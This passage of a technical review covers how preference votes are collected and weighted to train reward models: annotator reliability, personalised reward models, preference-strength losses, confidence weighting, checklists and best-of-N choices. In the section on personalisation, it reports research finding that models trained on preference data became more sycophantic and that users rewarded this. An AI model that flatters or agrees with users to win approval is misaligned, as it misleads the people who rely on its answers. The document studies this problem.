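where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. Suppose three annotators with a reliability of 0.8 outvote two with a reliability of 0.5. P is 2.4/3.4 = 0.71, and with λ = 1 the weight is 0.56. It would be 0.51 if all five were equally reliable and 0.88 if they were unanimous. The formula never takes a pair below half the weight of a unanimous one, so the weighting is fairly gentle.

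Huang and colleagues trained policies directly, without a reward model. They trained two base models on the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used labels from an equal-weight vote. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, without and with the reliability method.

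| Training method | MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | MultiPref, Qwen 2.5 7B | HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

All 12 results improved, as did 10 of 12 on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard. The largest gains came with SimPO, partly because plain SimPO did badly on HelpSteer2. The Llama model trained with plain SimPO on that dataset won 6.1% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, down from 36.9% before any preference training. The reliability method raised this only to 26.1%.

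It is less clear that knowing which annotators were reliable caused the gains. With Llama and DPO on MultiPref, the inferred labels alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, while the weights alone raised it only to 35.8%. But the inferred labels also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, and Huang and colleagues drop ties from the training set. Much of the benefit could come from dropping contested pairs, which doesn't require annotator identifiers. They tested a filter that removed the pairs with the lowest annotator confidence, and it reached 36.1%. A better control would drop as many pairs as their method does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

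The HelpSteer2 results are harder still to interpret because the dataset has no annotator identifiers. Huang and colleagues treated each vote's position in the list as its annotator, which turns about a thousand people into six "annotators". They point out that these six differ in their scores, and that positions 3 and 4 (counting from 0) show larger gaps between the two responses. But if the list follows the order of recruitment, the later positions exist only for contested pairs that needed extra annotators, so the differences may come from the pairs rather than the people.

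### When a consistent minority looks like noise

A reliability model judges each annotator against correct labels that it infers mostly from everyone else's votes. Suppose ten people judge many pairs that differ mainly in length. Seven always choose the longer response and three always choose the shorter one. The longer response is A in half the pairs and B in the rest.

The vote shares give the longer response a 70% chance of being the true answer on every pair. The first update therefore estimates that the seven are right 70% of the time and the three are right 30% of the time. The minority's votes then count for the longer response, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other side. Each of the ten votes favours the longer response by 7 to 3, so its probability rises to 99.98%. The next update estimates that the seven are right 99.98% of the time and that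 the three are almost never right.

Yet these three people gave perfectly consistent answers. In Huang and colleagues' weighting, 1 − H for such a pair would rise from 0.12 to almost 1, so a seven-to-three vote would count as unanimous.

Real minorities agree with the majority on many pairs, which makes the problem harder to spot. Their reliability would be a little below average, like a slightly careless person's. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.65. Huang and colleagues found that the few annotators below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few pairs, but that doesn't explain the many scores between 0.5 and 0.65. They also write that the latent true preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but the calculation uses it as one.

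Methods that work without identifiers can make the same mistake. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) needs only one vote per pair. It leaves a vote at full weight if the model being trained ranks the pair the same way, and adjusts the weight otherwise. This worked well when the researchers had deliberately flipped 10% to 30% of the labels. But a model trained mostly on majority votes will also rank pairs differently from minority voters, whose votes are not mistakes.

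As an alternative, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to annotators who answer repeated questions inconsistently. The three annotators who prefer short answers would then keep their full weight. But consistency is a poor guide on factual tasks, because someone can repeat the same error about a medication dose every time. The Dawid-Skene model makes more sense for these tasks, provided that most annotators know the answer.

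### Reward models for groups and individuals

When people want opposite things, a pooled reward model may serve none of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one.

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns one reward model per group of annotators, and the groups don't have to be known in advance. It alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best fits their votes and retraining each model on the votes of the annotators assigned to it. It then trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

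To see what this changes, return to the college applicants, 80% of whom would rather not read about Pell Grants. Suppose the two groups' reward models give these scores:

| Answer | Majority | Minority | Weighted average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grants | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.80** | 0.0 |
| Mentions them briefly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | **0.7** |
| Opens with them | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.3 |

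The average favours leaving the grants out, while the worst-group rule favours a brief mention. A weakness of the worst-group rule is that it compares scores across groups. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores within a group, so adding 1 to all the minority's scores would fit the votes equally well. The lowest scores would then be 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the rule would favour leaving the grants out. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, for instance by measuring every score against the same reference answer.

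**Mixtures of shared rewards.** Training a separate model for each person would take far more votes than anyone gives. Low-rank methods, such as one called LoRe, learn a few basic reward functions that everyone shares, and then a handful of weights per person:

r(person, response) = w₁ φ₁(response) + w₂ φ₂(response) + …

Here φ₁ might reward thoroughness and φ₂ brevity. Suppose the long response about necklaces scores 1.5 higher than the short one on thoroughness and 2.0 lower on brevity. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the margin is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance of choosing the long response. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the margin is −0.95 and the chance is 28%. In practice the basic functions are learned in training and need not have such clear meanings. PAL, another method, similarly gives each person weights over a small set of typical users.

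In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train shared starting weights that can be adjusted to a new user with only a few votes. They also put extra emphasis on the users whose choices the model predicts worst, so that it doesn't neglect unusual tastes. This is the reverse of reliability weighting and has the opposite risk of emphasising users who click at random, since they are also hard to predict.

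**Hidden user variables.** Variational preference learning (VPL) summarises several of a person's earlier choices as a vector, which becomes an extra input to the reward model. The vector is a hidden, or latent, variable because nobody labels what it means. VPL can handle someone who wasn't in the training data, but it still needs a record of which votes came from the same person.

**Juries.** In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts how each annotator would vote. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six users from high-income families and six from low-income ones, and the system combines the predicted votes of annotators who fit that make-up. The output is still one decision, but the developer has openly chosen whose opinions count. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, using a low-rank model of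 each annotator as a potential juror. Both methods depend on accurate predictions of individual votes, which are hard to make.

### Do personalised models beat a pooled one?

The strongest evidence comes from datasets in which real people each gave many votes. In PRISM, the median participant made 19 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta with 3,603 annotators in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons each.

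Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared several methods on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. They selected prompts that seemed suited to personalisation and pairs on which AI judges disagreed, which should favour personalised methods. These are the accuracies with an eight-billion-parameter base model:

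| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Group preference optimisation | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% |

The pooled model easily outperformed the personalised models, but Ryan and colleagues trained it on the full datasets and trained the personalised models only on the filtered part. When they added a written description of each user to the pooled model's input, accuracy changed by less than the margin of error.

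Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a cleaner test. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero after training and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

For 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, accuracy was about 67% with either shared or personal weights, a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. Personal weights didn't help even for the users with the most data. For 60 new users, learning personal weights from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone. In PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's.

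LoRe did worse than the general-purpose reward model it was built on. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but only 61% on new ones, so it had memorised the votes. Its developers had published higher figures, but Eldagla and colleagues report that a data-processing bug affected those figures.

A null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal tastes. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in the data. In a synthetic population, each user's own weights were 91% accurate on new pairs, compared with 52% for a single shared set. An artificial preference in PRISM's responses raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences, but it could still miss weaker ones. The researchers also planted these preferences in the numerical representation that the model takes as input. That representation comes from a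 reward model trained on pooled preferences, which may have lost some of the features on which real people differ.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 PRISM participants evaluate four models two years after the original study. The participants talked to the models without knowing which was which. One was a standard eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Two were versions of it that the researchers had trained on PRISM votes with DPO, one on pooled votes and the other with a short learned code for each person. The fourth received a text description of the user in its prompt.

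| Model | Chosen first on the opening response | Rating compared with the standard model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on PRISM at all. Personalisation added 1.5 points to the ratings, a small but statistically significant difference. Among people who chose one of the two trained models first, about 53% chose the personalised one, a borderline significant result. When participants ranked the models after a longer conversation, the two did not differ significantly. The experiment tested policies, so it doesn't directly measure a personalised reward model.

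Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised, since different people ask about different things and their prompts give some indication of what they like. Another possible reason is that the responses on offer were too alike for annotators to express some of their preferences, which no voting method could then learn. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 21 language models mostly gave answers reflecting secular and individualist values. Of typical sets of four responses to everyday prompts, only 15% contained even one response that leaned towards traditional values.

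To avoid this in Community Alignment, they asked one model to write several deliberately different responses at once, which raised the figure from 15% to 60% in their tests. But Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in that dataset either, so a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation.

### Results from simulated users

Personalised methods often look much better when a language model plays the users, and a dataset's name can mislead readers about whether one did. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) includes a "PRISM" test with about 110,000 preferences. The profiles belong to real PRISM participants, but GPT-4o made the choices while role-playing them. Such a test measures whether a method can recover preferences that follow from a written profile, but real people's choices may not follow from their profiles.

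Kirk and colleagues measured how closely GPT-4o matched each participant by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in that person's place. Given the participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings were more accurate, as the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its accuracy fell to 32%. It also ranked the first-listed model best 45% of the time and the last-listed model best only 7% of the time, although the order was random.

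The simulations reproduced the broad order of the four models. But when the simulator judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the human result. Simulated users are therefore a poor way to measure an advantage as small as the one found with real people.

A benchmark's design can also exaggerate the need for personalisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) contains pairs of responses that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet one user's needs. Current reward models struggle on it, which shows that they can miss such needs, but the benchmark does not measure how often those needs decide a real choice.

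### The case for personalisation and the objections

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a pooled reward model serves an average user who may not exist. The model follows the majority on directness, formality, length and every other quality, but few people agree with the majority on all of them. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated qualities, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

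Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet every one of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to RLHF, but every way of combining preferences still favours somebody. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, as evidence that personalisation works. LaMP doesn't test which of two responses a person prefers, and the studies that do test this with real people have found much smaller gains.

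Those small gains are averages. If 2% of users gained five points of accuracy and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise by only 0.1 points. To settle the argument, a test would also have to report results for the worst-served users.

**Few votes per person.** Gârbacea replies that modern methods need only a few examples, but the results from LoRe and from five-comparison learning suggest otherwise. A more dependable remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population's when the data are thin:

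estimate = ω × (the person's own value) + (1 − ω) × (the population's value), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much people really vary, and V is the sampling error in one person's value. If V is four times τ², that person's value gets a weight of 0.2. With four times as many votes from that person, V falls to τ² and the weight rises to 0.5.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used shrinkage to convert a shared reward model's scores into predictions of how 1,394 PRISM participants would rate responses out of 100. The typical error fell from 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone to 23.7 with a separate conversion for each person, and to 23.3 with shrinkage. But accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person prefers stayed at 68.3%, which Raj shows was inevitable because stretching or shifting one person's scores doesn't change their order. Part of the improvement in rating error comes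 from accounting for some people rating everything more harshly, and this part appears even if the reward scores are scrambled. Reporting only rating error can therefore make personalisation look more useful for choosing responses than it is.

**Unstable preferences.** Gârbacea argues that some preferences, such as communication style, are steadier than others, in response to the objection that a personal model will fit noise where opinions are unsettled. PRISM-X gives this some support, since 92% of participants agreed that the description they had written of their ideal assistant two years earlier still fitted them.

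**Privacy.** An identifier links all of one person's votes. Gârbacea warns that a system could use seemingly harmless preferences to infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation. Replacing names with random codes doesn't prevent this, because the inference relies on the votes themselves.

Developers can at least avoid collecting personal details that add little. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics, against participants' personal rating habits. Only the link between gender and harshness held up statistically, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Ryan and colleagues likewise found that past choices predicted new ones better than demographics did. Without demographics, however, a developer can't check how well the model serves a particular group or assemble a jury from one. In PRISM-X, participants also found it more acceptable for a system to ask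 for their preferences (an average of 74 out of 100) than to infer them from their chats or characteristics (53).

**Telling users what they want to hear.** A model that learns what each person likes may learn to agree with them. In PRISM-X, AI graders scored the two models trained on human votes 0.5 points higher for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a user rating 2.3 points higher, even after adjusting for length. The 0.5-point difference is for the pooled and personalised models together, so it suggests a problem with training on preferences in general.

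The effect also depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in the English part of Community Alignment, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. A pooled model would learn almost nothing about agreement from these votes. But votes can balance because some people like agreement and others dislike it, and a personalised model could learn to agree with those who like it.

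Gârbacea proposes limiting what a system may personalise. Tone, length and level of detail can adapt to the user, while factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Political and other value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards. A reward model with separate shared and personal parts makes these limits easier to enforce, because a developer can keep accuracy in the shared part. But tone would still be personalised, and a model can flatter someone through tone alone.

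## Asking annotators for more than a choice

Annotators could often state directly what a personalised model has to infer from many votes. Someone who picks the long response about necklaces might add that it is only slightly better, or that it is more thorough but duller. The table lists the main ways to collect such structured judgements, with invented example answers.

| What annotators do | Example | How it enters training |
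|---|---|---|
| Give a tie or a strength | "Slightly better" | As a soft label, or as a weight or offset in the loss |
| Rate attributes | Accuracy 5, brevity 2 | The model predicts each rating, and a formula combines them |
| Write a reason | "The short one never explains its advice" | The model learns to write a reason before its verdict |
| State their confidence | "70% sure" | As a soft label or a weight |
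| Answer a checklist | "Does it answer the question? Yes" | Passes form pairs with fails, or a formula adds up the answers |
| Mark faulty passages | Highlight a false claim | The model predicts faults, and each one lowers the score |
| Pick the best of several | One response out of eight | The winner forms a pair with one of the others |
| Discuss, then vote | Change a vote after hearing an objection | The final votes replace the first ones |

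Extra questions take time that annotators could spend on other pairs. A structured judgement therefore has to be worth more than the plain votes the same money would buy, and few of the experiments below tested whether it is.

### Strength of preference in the loss

Wang and colleagues left ties out of the HelpSteer2-Preference scale so that annotators would look harder for small differences. They coded "slightly better" as m = 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, and tested two ways of adding m to the Bradley-Terry loss. In the table, Δ is the reward margin in favour of the chosen response, and the push is how strongly training widens that margin for a "much better" pair.

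| Loss | Formula | Push at Δ = 0.8 | Push at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −ln σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Margin | −ln σ(Δ − m) | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(Δ) | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the lead up until it is well above m. The scaled loss has the same effect as counting the pair m times, which changes the target. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, half the labels are "much better" for the long response and half are "slightly better" for the short one. The ordinary loss gives a prediction of 50%, but the scaled loss gives 75% for the long response because each label in its favor counts three times as much. The scaled loss may suit a developer who cares about how much people gain from a response, but it is wrong for one who wants to know how many people prefer it.

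### Ratings and comparisons on matched data

Some reward models learn from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. Wang and colleagues were the first to test the two approaches against each other on matched data. Annotators rated both responses to each prompt on five attributes and then compared them, so both methods used the same prompts and responses. The rating models learned to predict the ratings by minimising squared error, and the comparison models learned from 6,766 pairs. All started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

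| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | **93.7** |

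The best rating model and the best comparison model performed about equally well. Recording the strength of each preference added 1.2 points with the scaled loss but nothing with the margin loss, so the benefit depends on how the loss uses that strength. Combining ratings and comparisons added 0.7 points to the helpfulness model, again only with the scaled loss. Extrapolating from the helpfulness model through the combined one then raised the score to 94.1, after a search over nearly 30 settings.

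These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each score has a margin of error of about one point, although differences between models tested on the same items are somewhat more reliable. When the researchers trained policies directly with the three comparison losses, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged only from 40.4% to 41.1%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The design also doesn't show how good the comparisons would have been without the ratings. Annotators scored both responses on five attributes just before choosing between them, and the combined preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Annotators who are asked only to choose may do so more hastily.

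Comparisons added some detail that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, comparison models trained on preferences calculated from the ratings performed relatively badly. Developers who need comparisons should therefore ask for them directly.

### Treating strength as a share of people

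Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference strength, merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper's method instead turns every answer into a soft label, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The label goes into the usual cross-entropy loss.

The theory behind this method rests on one assumption, which is that the average label on a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If 80% of people do, the most precise answers that satisfy the assumption are these:

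| Scale | Answers | Variance of one label |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 1 (80% of the time), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| With ties | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.01 |

Labels from all three scales have the same average, so with unlimited data they would produce the same model. With limited data, less variable labels are better. Liu and colleagues prove that a finer scale never raises the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new data, but the trained model won't necessarily be better.

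The assumption is hard for annotators to meet. With five levels, one answer in the table is as precise as 16 plain votes, which is possible only if annotators already have a good idea of what other people think. Also, if everyone slightly prefers the first response, the true share of people who prefer it is 100%, but the average label is only 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This settles what the label means by having annotators predict public opinion instead of giving their own.

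Their experiments can't show whether people can do this, because the labels came from a large reward model. The researchers converted its scores to probabilities and drew labels that met the assumption by design. They then trained two small models five times each and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
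| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, however, every model scored between 93% and 94%.

A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With the Gemma model, making 25% of the pairs ties raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9%, but 50% and 75% lowered it slightly. Llama's accuracy rose and fell without a clear pattern. Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. With 25% ties, the loss against the simulated probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. Training only on ties failed, since a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

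An older approach, the Rao-Kupper model, predicts ties as a separate outcome. An extra parameter, λ, controls how common ties are. If λ is 2 and two responses have equal scores, each response wins a third of the time and a third of the votes are ties. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated for training a policy, which uses only the scores.

People also differ in how readily they say "much better". *ResponseRank* deals with this by comparing strengths only within one annotator's answers. Suppose an annotator clearly preferred the winner of one pair and slightly preferred the winner of another, and the model gives them margins of a and b. The training loss is the negative logarithm of

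[eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1)] × [eᵇ / (eᵇ + 1)]

which is the probability of ranking the clear preference first, the slight one second and a margin of zero last. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 the loss is 1.15, and with the two margins swapped it is 1.49. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases. With only one pair to rank, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

On MultiPref, over 30 training runs, annotators' stated strength of preference improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. This is the strongest result here, but it requires four votes per pair. The ordinary model also didn't use the vote shares, so training on soft labels might have produced some of the same gain. Annotators'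 response times didn't help, possibly because they included time spent on other questions.

### Attributes, marked faults and written reasons

Ratings by attribute can show why a response won, and they let a developer change the weight of each attribute later. They don't necessarily improve the overall score. In the matched comparison above, the model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than the one trained on all five attributes.

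Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, found a similar result for generated images. They used about 5,000 images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict this rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as brightness or whether the image matched the verbs in the prompt, and then combined them with a weighted sum. The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even though the others needed extra labels. But when annotators compared the images that the two kinds of model ranked highest, they were unsure about half the time and otherwise split almost evenly.

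The attribute scores came from AI models, so poor scores may explain the result. To test whether the choice of attributes mattered, Collins and colleagues replaced human satisfaction with an artificial rule based only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference, while training only on the wrong ones made predictions much worse. Attribute ratings can therefore help if developers know what people base their judgements on, but developers usually don't know this.

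The same study timed people as they compared images. An overall judgement took 53 seconds on average. Separate judgements on eight attributes took from 13 seconds ("funny") to 56 ("distorted"), and 186 seconds in total. A developer could collect about three and a half overall judgements in that time. Many attribute answers were also uninformative, since annotators were unsure 99% of the time about which image was funnier.

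**Marked faults.** Annotators can also highlight the words that are wrong or unsafe. A reward model can then learn to predict the probability of a fault in each sentence, using cross-entropy, and subtract a penalty for each expected fault. These penalties show which sentence a policy should change, which a single score for a 356-word response doesn't. But annotators have to read closely and may mark different stretches of text for the same fault, so the developer needs a rule for when two marks count as agreement. Highlighting also misses faults that have no specific location, such as an omission or a dull overall tone. The results for attributes suggest that developers should test marked faults against extra overall choices before paying for them at scale.

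HelpSteer2-Preference includes a written explanation for each choice. Wang and colleagues trained models to read both responses, write an explanation and then name the winner. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained on up to three explanations per pair and 86.1 when trained on only one. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the winner. The researchers suggest that a model can find better reasons for a choice on its own than by imitating people's explanations, but they caution that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure.

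Writing a reason might still make annotators choose more carefully. This experiment couldn't detect such a benefit, because every model was trained on data from annotators who had written reasons. A developer could test for it by asking a random half of annotators for reasons, then comparing models trained only on each half's choices.

### Stated confidence

AISI lists confidence weighting as an open question in its research agenda. It suggests two versions, one that gives less weight to choices a person is unsure about and another that gives less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

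For questions with a right answer, a standard formula gives each vote a weight of ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the voter's stated chance of being right. The side with the larger total wins. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the optimal way to combine independent votes if the stated chances are accurate.

Suppose the three people who chose the long response about necklaces were 55% confident, and the two who chose the short one were 90% confident. Each of the three votes has a weight of 0.20 and each of the two has a weight of 2.20, so the short response wins by 3.79. Applying the logistic function gives a 98% chance that it is the right answer. Yet 60% of the annotators preferred the long response. Averaging their stated probabilities gives 37% for the long response.

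The formula is suitable for judging which response has the correct facts, but not which response people like, because annotators' confidence doesn't change how many of them prefer each response. It also gives a lot of influence to anyone who overstates their confidence, since a vote at 99% counts more than five times as much as one at 70%. Testing annotators on items with known answers can show whose confidence deserves that much weight.

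Laboratory experiments support the method on simple factual tasks. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, confidence-weighted votes were significantly more accurate than plain majority votes for six of the eight group sizes tested, and no worse for the other two. Part of the gain came from breaking ties in groups with an even number of people.

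The independence assumption is harder to meet in preference annotation. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists who look at the same poor X-ray and make the same mistake. Annotators also read the same two responses, and a fluently written false claim could lead them all to choose the wrong response with confidence.

Evidence on language models is more limited. Stiennon and colleagues found that even low-confidence labels were worth including. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger (2026)* reports better results from discarding low-confidence labels, but a small language model supplied both the labels and the confidence, and people's confidence may not be as useful. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, keeping only the most confident 30% of labels raised the larger model's score on the study's main measure from 65.9% to 67.7%.

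Asking for probabilities can also reduce the number of annotators needed for soft labels. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label images with probabilities. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on soft labels made from the votes of many more people, but each probability judgement took much longer than a vote.

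### Checklists and the agreement trap

A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow yes-or-no questions. It works well with prescriptive guidelines because each question can stand for one rule. The simplest way to score a response is to add up the answers with learned weights, as the video reward model VisionReward does. But a checklist of three questions can produce at most eight different scores, so many responses will tie.

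*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a Bradley-Terry model on pass-or-fail judgements. Annotators judge one video at a time on one quality, such as whether it obeys the laws of physics. The researchers then pair videos that passed with videos that failed, even if the two were made from different prompts. Ten judgements, with six passes and four fails, give 24 training pairs.

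Pass-or-fail questions were chosen partly because annotators agreed on them more often. Five people agreed 77% of the time on pass-or-fail questions and 55% of the time on comparisons. Much of that gap arises because comparisons have more possible answers. The published kappas of 0.49 and 0.35 imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on pass-or-fail questions and 30% on comparisons. After correcting for chance, agreement is still higher on pass-or-fail questions, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

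Higher agreement among annotators is not evidence of a better reward model. For example, annotators would agree perfectly if the instructions told them to choose the longer response. Agreement can rise because the question is easier, because it leaves out something people care about, or because developers discarded the dissenting votes. The main experiments in *SoliReward* didn't train a reward model on the comparison labels, so they can't show which format was better for training.

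Other evidence favors comparisons. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, simulated people judging subjective qualities such as how toxic a comment is. Under most conditions, comparisons recovered the average opinion better than majority votes on single items. Each simulated person has a different threshold for calling something toxic, which affects yes-or-no answers but, like leniency, cancels out in comparisons. Real annotators may behave differently, but the result shows why a developer can't choose a format from agreement figures alone.

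*Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)* describes a more useful test, which measured the reward model itself. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. Giving them guidelines and a list of desired attributes for each pair improved on the starting reward model by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also let them use search engines and strong language models, improved on it by 3.2 points. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of guidelines alone is uncertain. Some of the full procedure's gain may come from the language models' judgments.

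A change to the training data can have a benefit that barely shows up in reward-model accuracy. Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos to the training data as ties, which keeps the scores of good videos close together. Accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but a video generator trained with the new reward model scored 0.900 on a test of how realistic people look, compared with 0.869 for one trained with the old model. This is probably because the old model gave a few good videos very high scores and the generator learned to copy their quirks.

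### Choosing the best of several responses

An annotator can pick the best of N responses instead of comparing two. The usual method then pairs the winner with a random loser or with the worst response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses how N affects what the reward model learns.

Their theory is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random draw. When there are many possible responses, one that beats a share F of them has a learned score close to (N − 1) ln F plus a constant. The table compares a response that beats 90% of the others with one that beats 50%.

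| N | Learned margin between them | Chance that the winner is below average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 6% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 0.002% |

"Below average" here means in the worse half. A larger N widens the margins, so small errors in the scores are less likely to reverse a ranking. But it makes comparisons between two poor responses very rare, so the model learns little about which is worse. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a large N is better when labels are scarce and a small N is better when they are plentiful.

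In an experiment on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts, a reward model supplied the labels. Training on 2,048 choices, each of the best among 16 responses, gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 choices between two. This would save three-quarters of the annotation work only if picking the best of 16 took no more work than picking the better of two. A person would have to read 32,768 responses to make the 2,048 choices, but 16,384 to make the 8,192.

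A tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues underestimate this as about log₂ N, or four, which is the number of rounds. With 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 choices would take 30,720 comparisons. Large sets therefore make more sense for images, which people can take in at a glance, than for long text.

Keeping only one pair per set also wastes information, because the winner beat all the other responses. The loss can use the whole choice:

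loss = −ln [exp(r(best)) / (exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(N)))]

With two responses, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses to the candidate pool improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. The researchers explain that mediocre responses help the model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones.

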